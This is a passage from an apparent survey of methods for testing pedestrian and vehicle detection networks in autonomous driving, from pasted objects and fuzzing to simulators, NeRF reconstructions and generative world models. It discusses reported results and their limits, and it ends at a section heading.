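### Searching for positions that cause errors

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) automates the test with a program called MetaOD. The program uses YOLACT to cut objects out of photographs, keeps the largest tenth, and picks one whose pixels resemble an object of the same class in the target photograph. It then resizes the cut-out to the average size of that class there. This sizing method is crude for street scenes, where a car's correct size depends on its distance.

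MetaOD inserts an object where it does not overlap the original objects, and checks only the detections of the originals. Wang and Su exclude the inserted object from the check because unnatural blending could make a detector miss it.

A trial with 50 photographs and eight detectors compared pasting a bird at random with pasting it close to an existing object. Random placement caused errors in 1,454 of 14,850 images (9.8%), and placement near an object caused errors in 2,529 (17.0%). The main test used the second method on 500 photographs, with four commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft and four public models. In one street scene, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output after another vehicle was added.

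Wang and Su report errors in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%. According to their tables, this total includes 9,386 images that MetaOD made by moving an object that had already caused an error, all of which produced errors again. Without these images, the rate is 28,959 of 282,820, or 10.2%. Neither rate estimates how often errors occur in ordinary traffic, because MetaOD was designed to choose positions likely to cause them. Wang and Su checked about 800 of the failures by hand and found only missed objects and detections of objects that were not there, with no wrong classes or badly placed boxes. They do not report what share of the failures were genuine.

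They also retrained a small detector on driving photographs. Continued training on the 900 original images gave a mean AP of 9.3. Adding 900 composites that had caused errors raised it to 10.5, while adding 900 unselected composites lowered it to 8.6. The test set had only 100 images. The composites kept the labels of the original images, so the inserted objects were unlabeled, and training on them could teach the detector to ignore such objects.

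In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues apply the test to one object at a time. They paste other objects around a person hundreds of times, at five distances, and calculate the share of attempts that break the rule. A tester could use this failure rate to rank the people in a photograph by how easily the network stops detecting them.

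### Fuzzing labelled street scenes

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) fuzzed five semantic segmentation networks with altered Cityscapes photographs. Unlike Wang and Su, they started from labelled images and updated the labels with each change, so they also checked the networks' predictions on the inserted object.

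Their program pastes a car or person, without adding a shadow, at the same pixel position it had in its original photograph. The object's size is then about right if both cameras are alike and both roads run towards the same part of the picture. The program checks the second condition only roughly, by requiring the vanishing points to lie in the same quarter of the image. It also requires the lower left corner of the object's box to be on the road and the object's median brightness to be within about 2% of that of the area it covers.

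Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 images: 50,000 with an added car, 50,000 with an added person, and 50,000 in which an existing car changed colour. Adding a car or person took about 0.6 seconds on average, whereas labelling one Cityscapes photograph by hand took over 90 minutes.

A run counted as a failure when the share of correctly classified pixels was at least one percentage point lower than for the original image. The five networks produced 1,210 failures in 750,000 runs, or about one in 620. Added cars caused 877 of them, added people 280, and changes of colour 53. In the worst published example, a car hid part of a lorry and one network labelled parts of the lorry that were still visible as building, which lowered the score by 23.3 points.

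This rate is far below Wang and Su's 10.2%, but the two tests define failure differently. One percent of a Cityscapes image is about 20,000 pixels, and a pedestrian 34 pixels tall and 12 wide covers at most 408. A network could therefore lose 40 such pedestrians without failing this test, while losing one would count as a failure under Wang and Su's rule.

The three researchers then judged whether the images that caused the failures could have come from a real street. They checked every failure of five points or more and a tenth of the smaller ones, and rejected an image if any of them found it unrealistic. The table shows the share they accepted as genuine.

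| Network | Fall of 1 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 89% | 33% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 57% | 53% | 47% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 62% | 25% | no failures |
| SDCNet | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 72% | 33% | no failures |

For four of the five networks, large failures were genuine less often than small ones. SDCNet was the exception, but its two perfect scores may come from very few images, since the five networks together had only 20 failures of more than ten points. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers review the largest drops in score first, but many of those cases would involve cars that are the wrong size or pasted over a pedestrian.

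Reviewers can reject an unrealistic image in a few seconds, so even a high share of false alarms wastes little time. But the reviewers had designed the method themselves, and they judged only whether the images looked realistic. They did not test whether any of the errors would make a car drive dangerously.

### Opening a car's doors

Cut-outs can't change shape, so a tester who wants a parked car with an open door needs a 3D model. In UrbanCAD, Lu and colleagues build one from a single photograph. A user marks a car, and the software cuts it out and finds the most similar of more than 26,000 free vehicle models. It then assigns glass, rubber and metal to the appropriate parts and adjusts the colours to match the photograph. The result keeps the library model's shape. Its doors and wheels are usually separate parts, so they can move, although someone may have to set up the hinges by hand.

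Lu and colleagues tested four instance segmentation networks: a small YOLOv8 model trained on COCO, and three versions of Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes, with backbones called ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Swin-L. They first inserted cars in normal condition and removed one part of the method at a time. They also tried cars from Wonder3D, a model that generates a 3D object from one picture. These are the IoUs over all vehicles for cars driving normally along the road:

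| Test images | YOLOv8 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UrbanCAD | 74.08 | 70.28 | 76.40 | 83.83 |
| Without fitted materials | 69.21 | 67.28 | 72.89 | 84.33 |
| Without estimated lighting | 73.11 | 65.45 | 74.09 | 82.57 |
| Wonder3D cars | 70.66 | 61.85 | 71.32 | 73.15 |
| Similar real frames | 68.27 | 66.15 | 73.04 | 86.89 |

In the version without estimated lighting, six identical lamps around the car replaced the light of the street. With this lighting, the ResNet-50 version lost 4.8 points and YOLOv8 lost only one. With plain materials, YOLOv8 lost 4.9 points, while Swin-L did slightly better. The effect of a flaw in a composite can therefore depend on the network.

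Lu and colleagues take the full method's generally higher scores as evidence of a small gap between their images and real ones. However, a composite should be as difficult as a real image, not easier. For all four networks, one of the two simplified versions scored closer to the real frames than the full method did. The real frames show different scenes, so this doesn't prove that the simplified cars are more realistic either.

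The door experiment avoids this problem because it compares the same rendered car with its doors closed and open. Lu and colleagues made five scenes with 150 frames in total and tested three of the networks:

| Network | Altered car, closed | Altered car, open | All vehicles, closed | All vehicles, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 81.06 | 72.20 | 75.76 | 75.08 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | 96.47 | 83.46 | 88.89 | 87.15 |
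| Mask2Former, Swin-L | 95.67 | 85.44 | 91.36 | 90.93 |

The IoU of the altered car fell by 8.9 to 13.0 points. Unrealistic paint or a poor shadow can't easily explain the fall, because either would affect both versions of the car, but a badly rendered door interior could.

All three networks' masks still had a large overlap with the car, so the likely error is an incomplete mask. If a network marked the body as before but missed a door that made up about 13% of the car's pixels, the IoU would fall from 96 to about 83. The door matters most to a cyclist passing a parked car, but an average can't show which pixels were missing.

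### Objects from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Through inpainting, it can fill a blank area of a photograph with a new object, guided by a description or reference picture. It matches the object's light and edges to the photograph without a 3D model of the street. However, it may draw something other than the requested object, and it does not supply an exact mask of the object.

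*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to add unusual objects to street images and test open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever class the user names in words. Every detector missed some objects, both real and generated. An object's position and the wording of the prompt seemed to affect detection more than what the object was. When the researchers placed objects at random on the road, the misses clustered in certain regions of the image, so a test that puts every object in the same spot might not reveal this weakness.

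A generated object might also be harder to detect because it looks artificial. In *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025), researchers reinserted 372 objects into driving scenes and ran BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. BEVFusion detected the reinserted objects with modestly lower confidence, and its boxes around other objects stayed almost identical. The edits therefore caused little disturbance, which is necessary in a metamorphic test if testers are to attribute a failure to the network when it no longer detects a pedestrian after an edit.

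Other recent tools produce data on a larger scale. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) inserts cars, lorries, barriers and traffic cones into driving video. It uses a language model that can read images to choose a position where the new object won't collide with anything in the first frame. *DILLEMA* (2025) instead describes a photograph in words, has a language model rewrite the description, and generates a new picture from it. If the detection of a distant cyclist then changes, the cause is harder to identify than after a local insertion, because DILLEMA can redraw the whole scene.

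Testers can also check composites with a separate detector. *ReactBench-AD* did this in case the driving models had failed to react to inserted hazards because the hazards looked fake. An off-the-shelf detector found the object in 99.3% of about 51,000 images, and most of the remaining objects were poorly lit or only partly in view. Some models also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles, which is stronger evidence that the look of the pasted objects was not the only problem.

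### Figures that exist only as images

Some human figures on real roads are only pictures, such as a person in an advertisement or a pedestrian projected onto the ground. Security researchers have shown that camera-based driver-assistance systems can classify projected figures as real people, which may cause a car to brake. Detectors learn the shapes and colours of real people, and their training images rarely include pictures of people labelled as pictures.

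As a remedy, the researchers propose a second check by several small networks, which separately examine the light the detected object reflects, its surface, its apparent depth and whether it fits its surroundings. A final step combines their results and rejects objects that appear to be flat images. This filter must almost never reject a real pedestrian, because that error is usually more dangerous than needless braking.

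The filter would also complicate tests with composite images. It might reject a pasted pedestrian because her lighting doesn't match the street, and the tester would record a miss that wouldn't have happened with a real pedestrian in the same place.

### Virtual traffic on a test track

Mixed-reality track tests also add virtual objects, but to the car's data rather than its camera images. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* describes one at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. A real car drives on empty roads while a computer simulates other traffic on a matching map. Roadside radios send the car each virtual vehicle's position, speed and heading ten times a second, in the format that real connected cars use.

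The Michigan team tested whether the car stopped for a virtual train and avoided a virtual vehicle that ran a red light. This let the team check the car's decisions and braking without risking a collision. The camera shows an empty road, so the car can pass both tests even if its segmentation network would miss a real train.

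## Testing in simulated and reconstructed scenes

A tester using a simulator can lower the sun or move the wall behind a pedestrian, which isn't possible in a composite image because most of it is still a fixed photograph. The software that renders the simulated image can also output its labels.

### From a scene description to an image

A scene description for CARLA lists the model, position and heading of every car and pedestrian, along with the camera's position, the weather and the height of the sun. Each model is a surface of small triangles with colours and textures. Unreal Engine, the game engine that CARLA runs on, projects the triangles onto the image and keeps the surface closest to the camera at each pixel. It then calculates the pixel's colour from the material and the light.

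Once the engine has determined which surface a pixel shows, it can store the pixel's distance and class number in separate output images, alongside the colour image. These labels fit the picture exactly, even where a dark coat meets a dark car and a human annotator would have to guess the boundary.

Such exact labels also include people who are too hidden for anyone to recognise. In a rendered crowd, other people may hide all of a pedestrian except a few pixels of one shoulder, and she is still labelled as an object. Unless the tester sets a minimum visible size, the test counts a false negative each time the network misses such a person, even though a human labeller would never have labelled her.

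### Instance masks for pedestrians in CARLA

*Instance Segmentation in CARLA* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2021) used release 0.9.11 of the CARLA simulator, which didn't output instance masks. Pedestrians and cyclists all had the same class number, so it couldn't be used to tell one pedestrian from another. The simulator stored each pedestrian's position but didn't link it to the pixels.

Lyssenko and colleagues made the link by working backwards from the image. For a pixel in column u and row v, at distance d along the camera's axis, the point in front of the camera is

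X = d · (u − u₀) / f,  Y = d · (v − v₀) / f,  Z = d

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. The software converts this point into the coordinates of the simulated town, and then into the coordinates of one pedestrian, whose 3D box CARLA supplies. If the point lies inside the box, the pixel gets that pedestrian's number.

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and a pixel 100 columns to the right of the centre shows a surface 20 metres away. The surface is then 2 metres to the right of the camera's axis. A woman stands there, and a man stands behind her, 35 metres away and 3.5 metres to the right. Both are on the same line of sight, so their 2D boxes in the image would both contain the pixel, but only the woman's 3D box would contain the surface point.

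The method fails if two 3D boxes overlap. CARLA's collision avoidance normally keeps people apart, and Lyssenko and colleagues left the case of people hugging or standing very close together to future work. Networks are especially likely to merge such people into one mask, so a test set made this way lacks some of the hardest cases for instance segmentation.

### Distances in a crowd

Lyssenko and colleagues used a test set of 746 images from one virtual town to compare two ways of labelling how far away each pedestrian is. They did not run a segmentation network on these images. Pedestrians appear in 355 of the images, with up to 21 in a single image and at distances of up to 90 metres.

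Earlier work estimated a pedestrian's distance as the median distance of all pedestrian pixels inside that person's 2D bounding box. This is accurate for someone standing alone, but in a crowd the box includes other people. In one example, the visible pixels of a partly hidden pedestrian were 36 metres away, but the box method gave 15 metres because someone at about that distance filled most of the box. Using the mean instead of the median gave about 25 metres and made the distances of many other pedestrians less accurate. For several people the two methods differed by more than 20 metres, and the box method usually placed them too close.

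Such an error matters when a test weights misses by distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and 36 metres in 2.6 seconds, so the wrong label would make a network's failure to detect the hidden pedestrian look much more urgent than it was.

### Changing one thing at a time

A simulator lets a tester repeat a scene with a single change and see whether the error remains. If a network misses the pedestrian beside a light pole because both fall into the same cell of its feature map, the gap between them in pixels should matter more than the gap in metres. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a gap of 0.2 metres at 25 metres is 16 pixels wide, and so is a gap of 0.4 metres at 50 metres. A tester could widen the gap step by step at both distances. If the network starts to find the pedestrian at 0.2 metres in the nearer scene and at 0.4 metres in the farther one,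 that would support the explanation.

However, changing one setting in the simulator can change several things in the picture. Moving the woman from 25 to 50 metres also halves her height in pixels and puts her in front of a different wall. The tester would need a control series without the pole to check that the network can find her at 50 metres.

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, took a real error apart in this way. They rendered scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and trained squeezeDet, a fast box detector, on 4,000 of them. In one scene the detector reported three cars where there was only one, seen from behind at a slight angle (a precision of 33.3%). They then rendered 150 variations of the scene for each of several kinds of change:

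| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Slight shifts in the car's position and orientation | 62.8% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position anywhere, same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position anywhere, any viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Position close to the camera, same viewing angle | 52.4% |

Recall stayed above 98%, so almost all the errors were extra boxes. Changing the background helped least, and the detector still produced about one false box for every correct one. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the error.

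Some of these differences are small for 150 images. Two sets with the same underlying precision could easily differ by 4 points, so the 6.5-point gap between close cars and cars at any distance is weak evidence of a real difference. The effect of the car's appearance also depends on the place. A different car raised precision by 47 points in the original spot, but by only 11 points when the background also varied.

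A retraining experiment gives better evidence about the effect of a car's closeness to the camera. Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with new scenes of a car close to the camera. On a general test set, precision rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead replaced the same 400 images with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the one misread picture, precision fell from 82.9% to 78.7%, probably because the network overfitted to that picture.

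### An automated search for the trigger

Fremont and colleagues chose each new variation by hand after looking at the last results. *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems*, the patent application by Doonan and colleagues that extends Hologram's method, describes a program that makes these choices itself:

1. The program runs a simulated drive through the network and stores each weakness with a link to the scenario that produced it.
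2. It changes one or more parameters of that scenario and generates a new simulation.
3. It runs the network again and checks whether the change materially affected the weaknesses.
4. If the evidence points to the parameter but is not yet conclusive, the program changes the same parameter further. If there was no effect, or the trend was negative, it tries a different parameter.
5. Once the evidence is sufficient, it records the parameter as the triggering condition. Otherwise it marks the case for human review.

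The parameters include an object's colour, size and angle, the brightness and texture of the background, glare, haze, snow, and how much of the object is hidden. The program can also start from a pedestrian the network never detects, because the simulator supplies ground truth. Hologram's two passes can't do this.

Doonan and colleagues don't define a material effect or say how much evidence is sufficient, and they report no experiment. Changing one parameter at a time can also miss triggers. Suppose the network misses a man in a dark coat under strong glare, and either the coat or the glare would be enough to hide him. If the program changes only the coat, the network still misses him, and the same happens if it restores the coat and removes the glare. The program would rule out both parameters, although both are triggers. The application allows several changes at once, which would solve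 this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten parameters, there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

### Searching without a known failure

A tester who has no failure to start from needs a distribution of scenes to search and a score that measures how badly the network did in each. For a scene x with a pedestrian whose true mask is g, one possible score is

F(x) = 1 − max IoU(p, g)

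where the maximum covers every mask p that the network labels as a person with a confidence of at least 0.5. The score is 0 for a perfect mask and 1 if no such mask touches her. If the network merges her with a neighbour of equal size, it is 0.5.

Random sampling draws scenes from the distribution, renders them and calculates F for each. If one scene in 1,000 causes a failure, 1,000 random scenes have a 63% chance of including at least one failure, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. Random sampling is slow to find rare failures, but the share of failing scenes is a fair estimate of the failure rate for that distribution.

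Optimisation uses the earlier scores to choose the next scene. If F rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as a pedestrian moves towards a pole, the program moves her closer. Optimisation can find a failure with far fewer images, as long as the score changes gradually, but it may return a hundred near-copies of the same failure and never try another street. The scenes it finds are also a biased sample, like the positions that MetaOD chose.

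Most published searches of this kind look for accidents. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into data-driven ones, which learn from recorded traffic; knowledge-based ones, which follow traffic rules or accident statistics; and adversarial ones. Adversarial methods are the most common, and many train the surrounding cars by trial and error to obstruct the tested car. Learning to generate dangerous situations is hard because the recorded data contain few of them.

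Searching for accidents is a poor way to find segmentation errors because, as Li and colleagues stress, a perception error doesn't necessarily affect the whole system. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the far pavement will usually drive on safely, so a search that scores only collisions would discard the scene. Scoring F instead would keep it, along with many other missed detections that would never have led to a crash.

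### Scenic and the overlapping cars

A tester has to specify which scenes are plausible before a program can sample them. If the program placed 12 cars at random, some would stand sideways on the road and others would overlap. Fremont and colleagues designed Scenic, a language in which a tester can describe a distribution of scenes in a few lines. The line `Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)` places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side. By default, the car faces along the road and its colour follows real-world statistics.

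The software draws random values for everything left unspecified and rejects any scene that breaks a requirement, for example because a car sticks out over the kerb. In the worst case it would reject scenes forever, but the reasonable scenarios that Fremont and colleagues tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took at most a few seconds. Ruling out impossible positions in advance reduced the number of attempts by a factor of three or more in some cases.

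The first test with Scenic compared a car detector's results in good and bad conditions. From sunshine at noon to rain at midnight, precision fell from 85.7% to 72.8%, and recall from 94.3% to 92.8%. The detector therefore missed only slightly more cars in the bad conditions, but a larger share of its detections were false or had badly drawn boxes. Time of day and weather changed together, so the figures don't show whether darkness or rain caused the drop.

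The main experiment concerned cars that partly hide each other. A short Scenic program put one car in view and a second car 4 to 10 metres behind it, shifted 1.25 to 2.75 metres to the left or right. The baseline was a detector trained on 5,000 images from an existing dataset, whose makers had let the game's own traffic software drive around while they took screenshots. For comparison, Fremont and colleagues replaced 250 of those images, or 5%, with overlapping cars. They trained each version eight times:

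| Training images | Precision, general test | Recall, general test | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 5% overlapping cars | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, and the general scores did not change. If the ± values are standard deviations over the eight runs, the gain in precision is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 1.6-point gain in recall could easily be chance. Recall was higher on overlapping cars than in the general test because those images contain exactly two cars, while general test images can contain many.

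Scenic has since been used with other simulators. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) describes Scenic scripts for CARLA in which cars also follow lanes, brake and change lanes, and compares how well large and small language models write such scripts. With such a model, a tester could describe a scene in ordinary words, but would have to check that the script matches the description.

### What the object library leaves out

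A search can only find failures that the simulator can show. The Grand Theft Auto scenes had 13 car models, and the Scenic library for the game defined cars but no pedestrians. Lyssenko and colleagues dressed CARLA's pedestrians in random clothes from a fixed wardrobe. If a simulator has no people in high-visibility vests or wheelchairs, sampling more scenes will not reveal that a network misses them.

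Repeated pedestrian models also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester renders 10,000 images using 20 pedestrian models, and the network fails on one of them because of its coat. That coat appears in about 500 images, which gives a 5% failure rate. The margin of error looks small because there are so many images, but the rate depends on one coat out of 20 and might have been zero or 15% with different models. The tester can get a more realistic margin of error by calculating the failure rate for each model first and then measuring how much those rates vary.

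### Driving by the network's output

Human judgement can also guide the search. In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) at the University of Wuppertal had two people control the same simulated car in CARLA. The "semantic driver" drove seeing only the coloured output of a semantic segmentation network. The safety driver saw the normal CARLA image and braked or steered whenever the semantic driver was about to drive dangerously. An intervention suggested that the network had misrepresented something important.

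Having a person make the driving decisions tests perception separately from the driving software. It also gives more weight to errors that affect a human driver, such as a missing pedestrian on the crossing, than to those that don't, such as a few wrong pixels on a distant roof.

Kowol and colleagues stopped training the network, a fast model called Fast-SCNN, after only five epochs (passes through the training images) so that it would make enough errors. It could recognise the road and nearby road users but did poorly on distant objects. The safety driver had to intervene every 3.34 kilometres on average. After each intervention, the drivers recorded a reason, such as an overlooked pedestrian or vehicle, a broken traffic rule, or boredom.

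For each of 50 interventions involving pedestrians, the software kept the last three seconds of driving, which gave 1,500 images in total. Kowol and colleagues put these into the training set in place of 1,500 original images and trained a new network for 200 epochs. The dangerous scenes contain many pedestrians, so an improvement might have come simply from seeing more people. They therefore made a control set of ordinary scenes with about as many pedestrian pixels. They tested the networks on 21 further dangerous scenes and 21 ordinary ones, and averaged the results over five runs:

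| Training images | Pedestrian IoU, dangerous scenes | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes | Mean IoU of all classes, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.460 | 0.494 | 0.695 |
| With more pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.691 |
| With dangerous scenes | 0.568 | 0.538 | 0.717 |

In Kowol and colleagues' table, pedestrian IoU on dangerous scenes rose by 0.108. Extra pedestrians alone, the control set, account for 0.080 of that gain, and choosing dangerous scenes added the remaining 0.028. The same choice lowered pedestrian IoU on ordinary scenes by 0.020 compared with the control. These results contradict the paper's text, which says that extra pedestrians alone had no positive effect and that the dangerous scenes raised pedestrian IoU by 2.19%. The 2.19 points are the gain in mean IoU over all classes. The benefit of choosing dangerous scenes is plausible but small, and the table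 gives no spread for the five runs.

The method also depends on the drivers. With practice, the semantic drivers learned to ignore small phantom pedestrians because earlier frames had shown nothing there, so they braked suddenly less often even though the network had not improved. Kowol and colleagues set rain and fog to zero and kept the sun well above the horizon in their ordinary training scenes, so those images covered only a narrow range of weather. The network did semantic rather than instance segmentation, so the results don't cover cases where a network merges several pedestrians into one instance.

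### Rebuilding a recorded drive

All these scenes come from handmade models of towns. A reconstructed scene starts with a real recording instead, which gives it real shopfronts, trees and parked cars. One common method is the neural radiance field, or NeRF, a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To calculate one pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight away from the camera and mixes the colours it meets:

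C = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ,  wᵢ = αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the colour at the i-th point and αᵢ is the share of the light that this point blocks. Suppose the line passes through thin haze with α = 0.1, then a coat with α = 0.9, then a solid wall. The pixel is 10% haze, 81% coat and 9% wall. Gaussian splatting mixes colours by the same formula but gets them from its cloud of soft blobs, which is usually faster.

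The software fits the scene by rendering the recorded views, comparing them with the real frames and adjusting the model until they match. Each moving car gets its own model inside a 3D box that follows it through the recording. A tester can delete a car, turn it or send it along a new path by editing its box. *DyRAD* (2026), which extends the approach to radar, describes such reconstruction as an established way to simulate camera and lidar data from places where the recording car never drove.

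### Emergency tests in NeRF scenes

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used edited NeRF scenes to imitate the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. They took 14 recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and removed the moving traffic. They then put one car back, stopped in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. The tested car would hit it after about four seconds unless it changed speed or direction. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other car's position, angle and speed.

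The test runs in a closed loop. The renderer produces the camera images, the driving model plans a path, and a simple motion model moves the car a short distance along that path. The renderer then produces images from the new position. The tested models, UniAD and VAD, are single neural networks that turn camera images into a path and also output the objects they detect. Ljungbergh and colleagues could therefore check whether a collision began with a failure to detect a car.

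They tested each network's path as predicted, and again after a correction step that pushes the path away from detected objects. As a baseline they used a simple rule that brakes when the network detects something in a corridor ahead. These are the collision rates:

| Driving method | Standing car | Head-on | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
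| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD, path as predicted | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, path as predicted | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, corrected path | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, corrected path | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

The simple rule crashed in every head-on run, as expected, because braking can't prevent a head-on crash. The runs with a stationary car are more informative, because the rule avoided the car in over 90% of them, while the networks' own paths, based on the same detections, usually led to a collision.

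The networks detected the obstacle in most cases. At 5 to 15 metres, UniAD detected the standing car 97% of the time and VAD always did. The standard was lenient, since a detection counted if it overlapped the car at all or its centre was within 2 metres. Detection scores on rendered replays of the original drives were close to those on the real images, so poor rendering is unlikely to explain most of the crashes. The fault was in the planning, but a tester who looked only at the collision rates might have tried to improve perception instead.

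Ljungbergh and colleagues left pedestrians out of the test because the renderer treats every moving object as rigid, and a walking person isn't. The renderer also can't reproduce rain accurately. Very close objects and large departures from the recorded path cause visible flaws, and these flaws affect the last moments before a collision most. In the head-on scenario, UniAD detected 97% of the cars at 15 to 25 metres but only 83% at 5 to 15 metres. Closer cars should be easier to detect, so the flaws may have contributed to this drop, although a car that close may also extend beyond the edge of the picture.

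### Views away from the recorded path

A reconstruction is weakest where the recording has no data. If a parked van hid a doorway throughout the drive, the software has no pixels to rebuild it from. Depth errors are harder to notice, because a pedestrian placed 1 metre too far away can still look right from the recorded position if she is on the correct line of sight. When the camera moves 3 metres sideways, she shifts by the wrong amount against the wall behind her, and parts of her may smear or separate.

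The usual quality check misses such errors. Researchers reconstruct the scene from some of the recorded frames and compare the rest with rendered images, but all the recorded frames come from the same path. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that this tests only interpolation in time. It instead used scenes reconstructed from the CARLA simulator, which can produce the true image for any camera position, including that of a different type of vehicle.

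Recorded data can also be used to check reconstructed scenes. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a map that contains the positions of traffic signs. It renders views from a position to the side of the recorded path and runs a sign detector on them. Recall falls when signs have lost their shape, which can reveal distortions that measures of image quality often miss. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) applies the idea to instance segmentation. It reconstructs each scene using only the front camera, renders the view of the front-left camera, and runs the same segmentation model on the rendered and real images. The real image serves as a reference from a viewpoint that the reconstruction did not use.

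Pedestrians remain difficult to reconstruct. According to *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier methods rendered pedestrians with incomplete shapes in lidar. Newer methods are much faster. *Instant NuRec* (2026) reconstructs a scene in a single pass through a network instead of fitting each scene separately. Its developers tested it by running a 3D detector on new views of 140 scenes and comparing precision and recall with those on real images. Faster reconstruction lets a tester use thousands of streets instead of 14, but it doesn't recover parts of a street that the camera never recorded.

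### Generative driving simulators

A generative driving simulator, or driving world model, fills those gaps with plausible invented imagery. It is a network that learns from large amounts of video and produces new driving footage according to the tester's instructions. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), generates matching video for several cameras. The user can specify the car's own movement, the positions of other road users, the surroundings and the road layout.

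*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) introduces the American robotaxi company's model for generating camera images and lidar data. The model builds on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars never recorded. Engineers control it through driving inputs, the scene's layout or written instructions. The published examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Generating pedestrians like this one could help with the shortage of images of people in unusual clothes. Waymo claims that the model stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splats do not, but it published no measurements to support the comparison.

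The announcement also contains no perception results, so a tester can't tell from it how often Waymo's network missed the person in the costume, or whether the system supplies a mask for her. Wayve has published somewhat more about GAIA-3, which followed GAIA-2 in December 2025. MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely* gives its size as 15 billion parameters, twice that of GAIA-2. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that it can create dangerous versions of scenes, show the same scene through another vehicle's cameras, and vary the appearance while the events stay the same. The last of these is a form of controlled variation. The company says that simulated tests closely matched real driving and that the share of rejected synthetic tests fell by a factor of five. These claims are about driving as a whole, and the report doesn't give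 the reasons for rejection. *BirdDreams* (2026) cites a work on GAIA-4, so a further version already exists.

Academic developers publish more figures. *InstaDrive* (2026) generated new video for the nuScenes validation scenes and ran an existing 3D detector on it. The detector's score was 86.38% of its score on the real video. The score combines average precision with errors in position, size and other properties. Part of the loss may come from the generator. If the layout includes a cyclist but the generated video doesn't show one, the test records a miss even though the detector is right to report nothing. CARLA doesn't have this problem because its image and labels come from the same surfaces.

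Long simulations add another source of error because small flaws can build up. A generator learns from recorded frames, but in a closed loop it has to continue from frames it made itself. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to cope with its own output, though its developers acknowledge that generating frames in sequence doesn't by itself remove this mismatch. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared driving world models and found none that did well on every measure. Models with convincing textures often violated physics, and those with stable geometry reproduced behaviour less faithfully. A pedestrian could therefore look right in each frame while her legs slide along the pavement, which matters for any test that follows people over time.

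Some developers now choose which scenes to generate based on the detector's weaknesses. In *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), a GPT-6 model constructs scenes containing the kinds of objects that a 3D detector currently handles badly, and a video generator turns them into training data. In the first round, adding about 17 synthetic frames per 100 real ones improved the detector more than adding nearly 100 per 100 real ones did in a baseline that replayed scenes from the dataset. The detector improved on real nuScenes images, so the generated scenes must have contained something useful. However, a slightly wrong image can still help in training, but in a test it can cause a correct output to be counted as an error.

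## Separating network failures from rendering faults

A network can miss a pedestrian in a rendered image for three reasons. It may have a weakness that would also make it miss her on a real street. The renderer may have drawn a figure that doesn't look like a real person. Or the label may describe something the image doesn't show. A tester can expect retraining to help only with the first problem, so they need to know which of the three occurred.

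### Checking the label and the rendering

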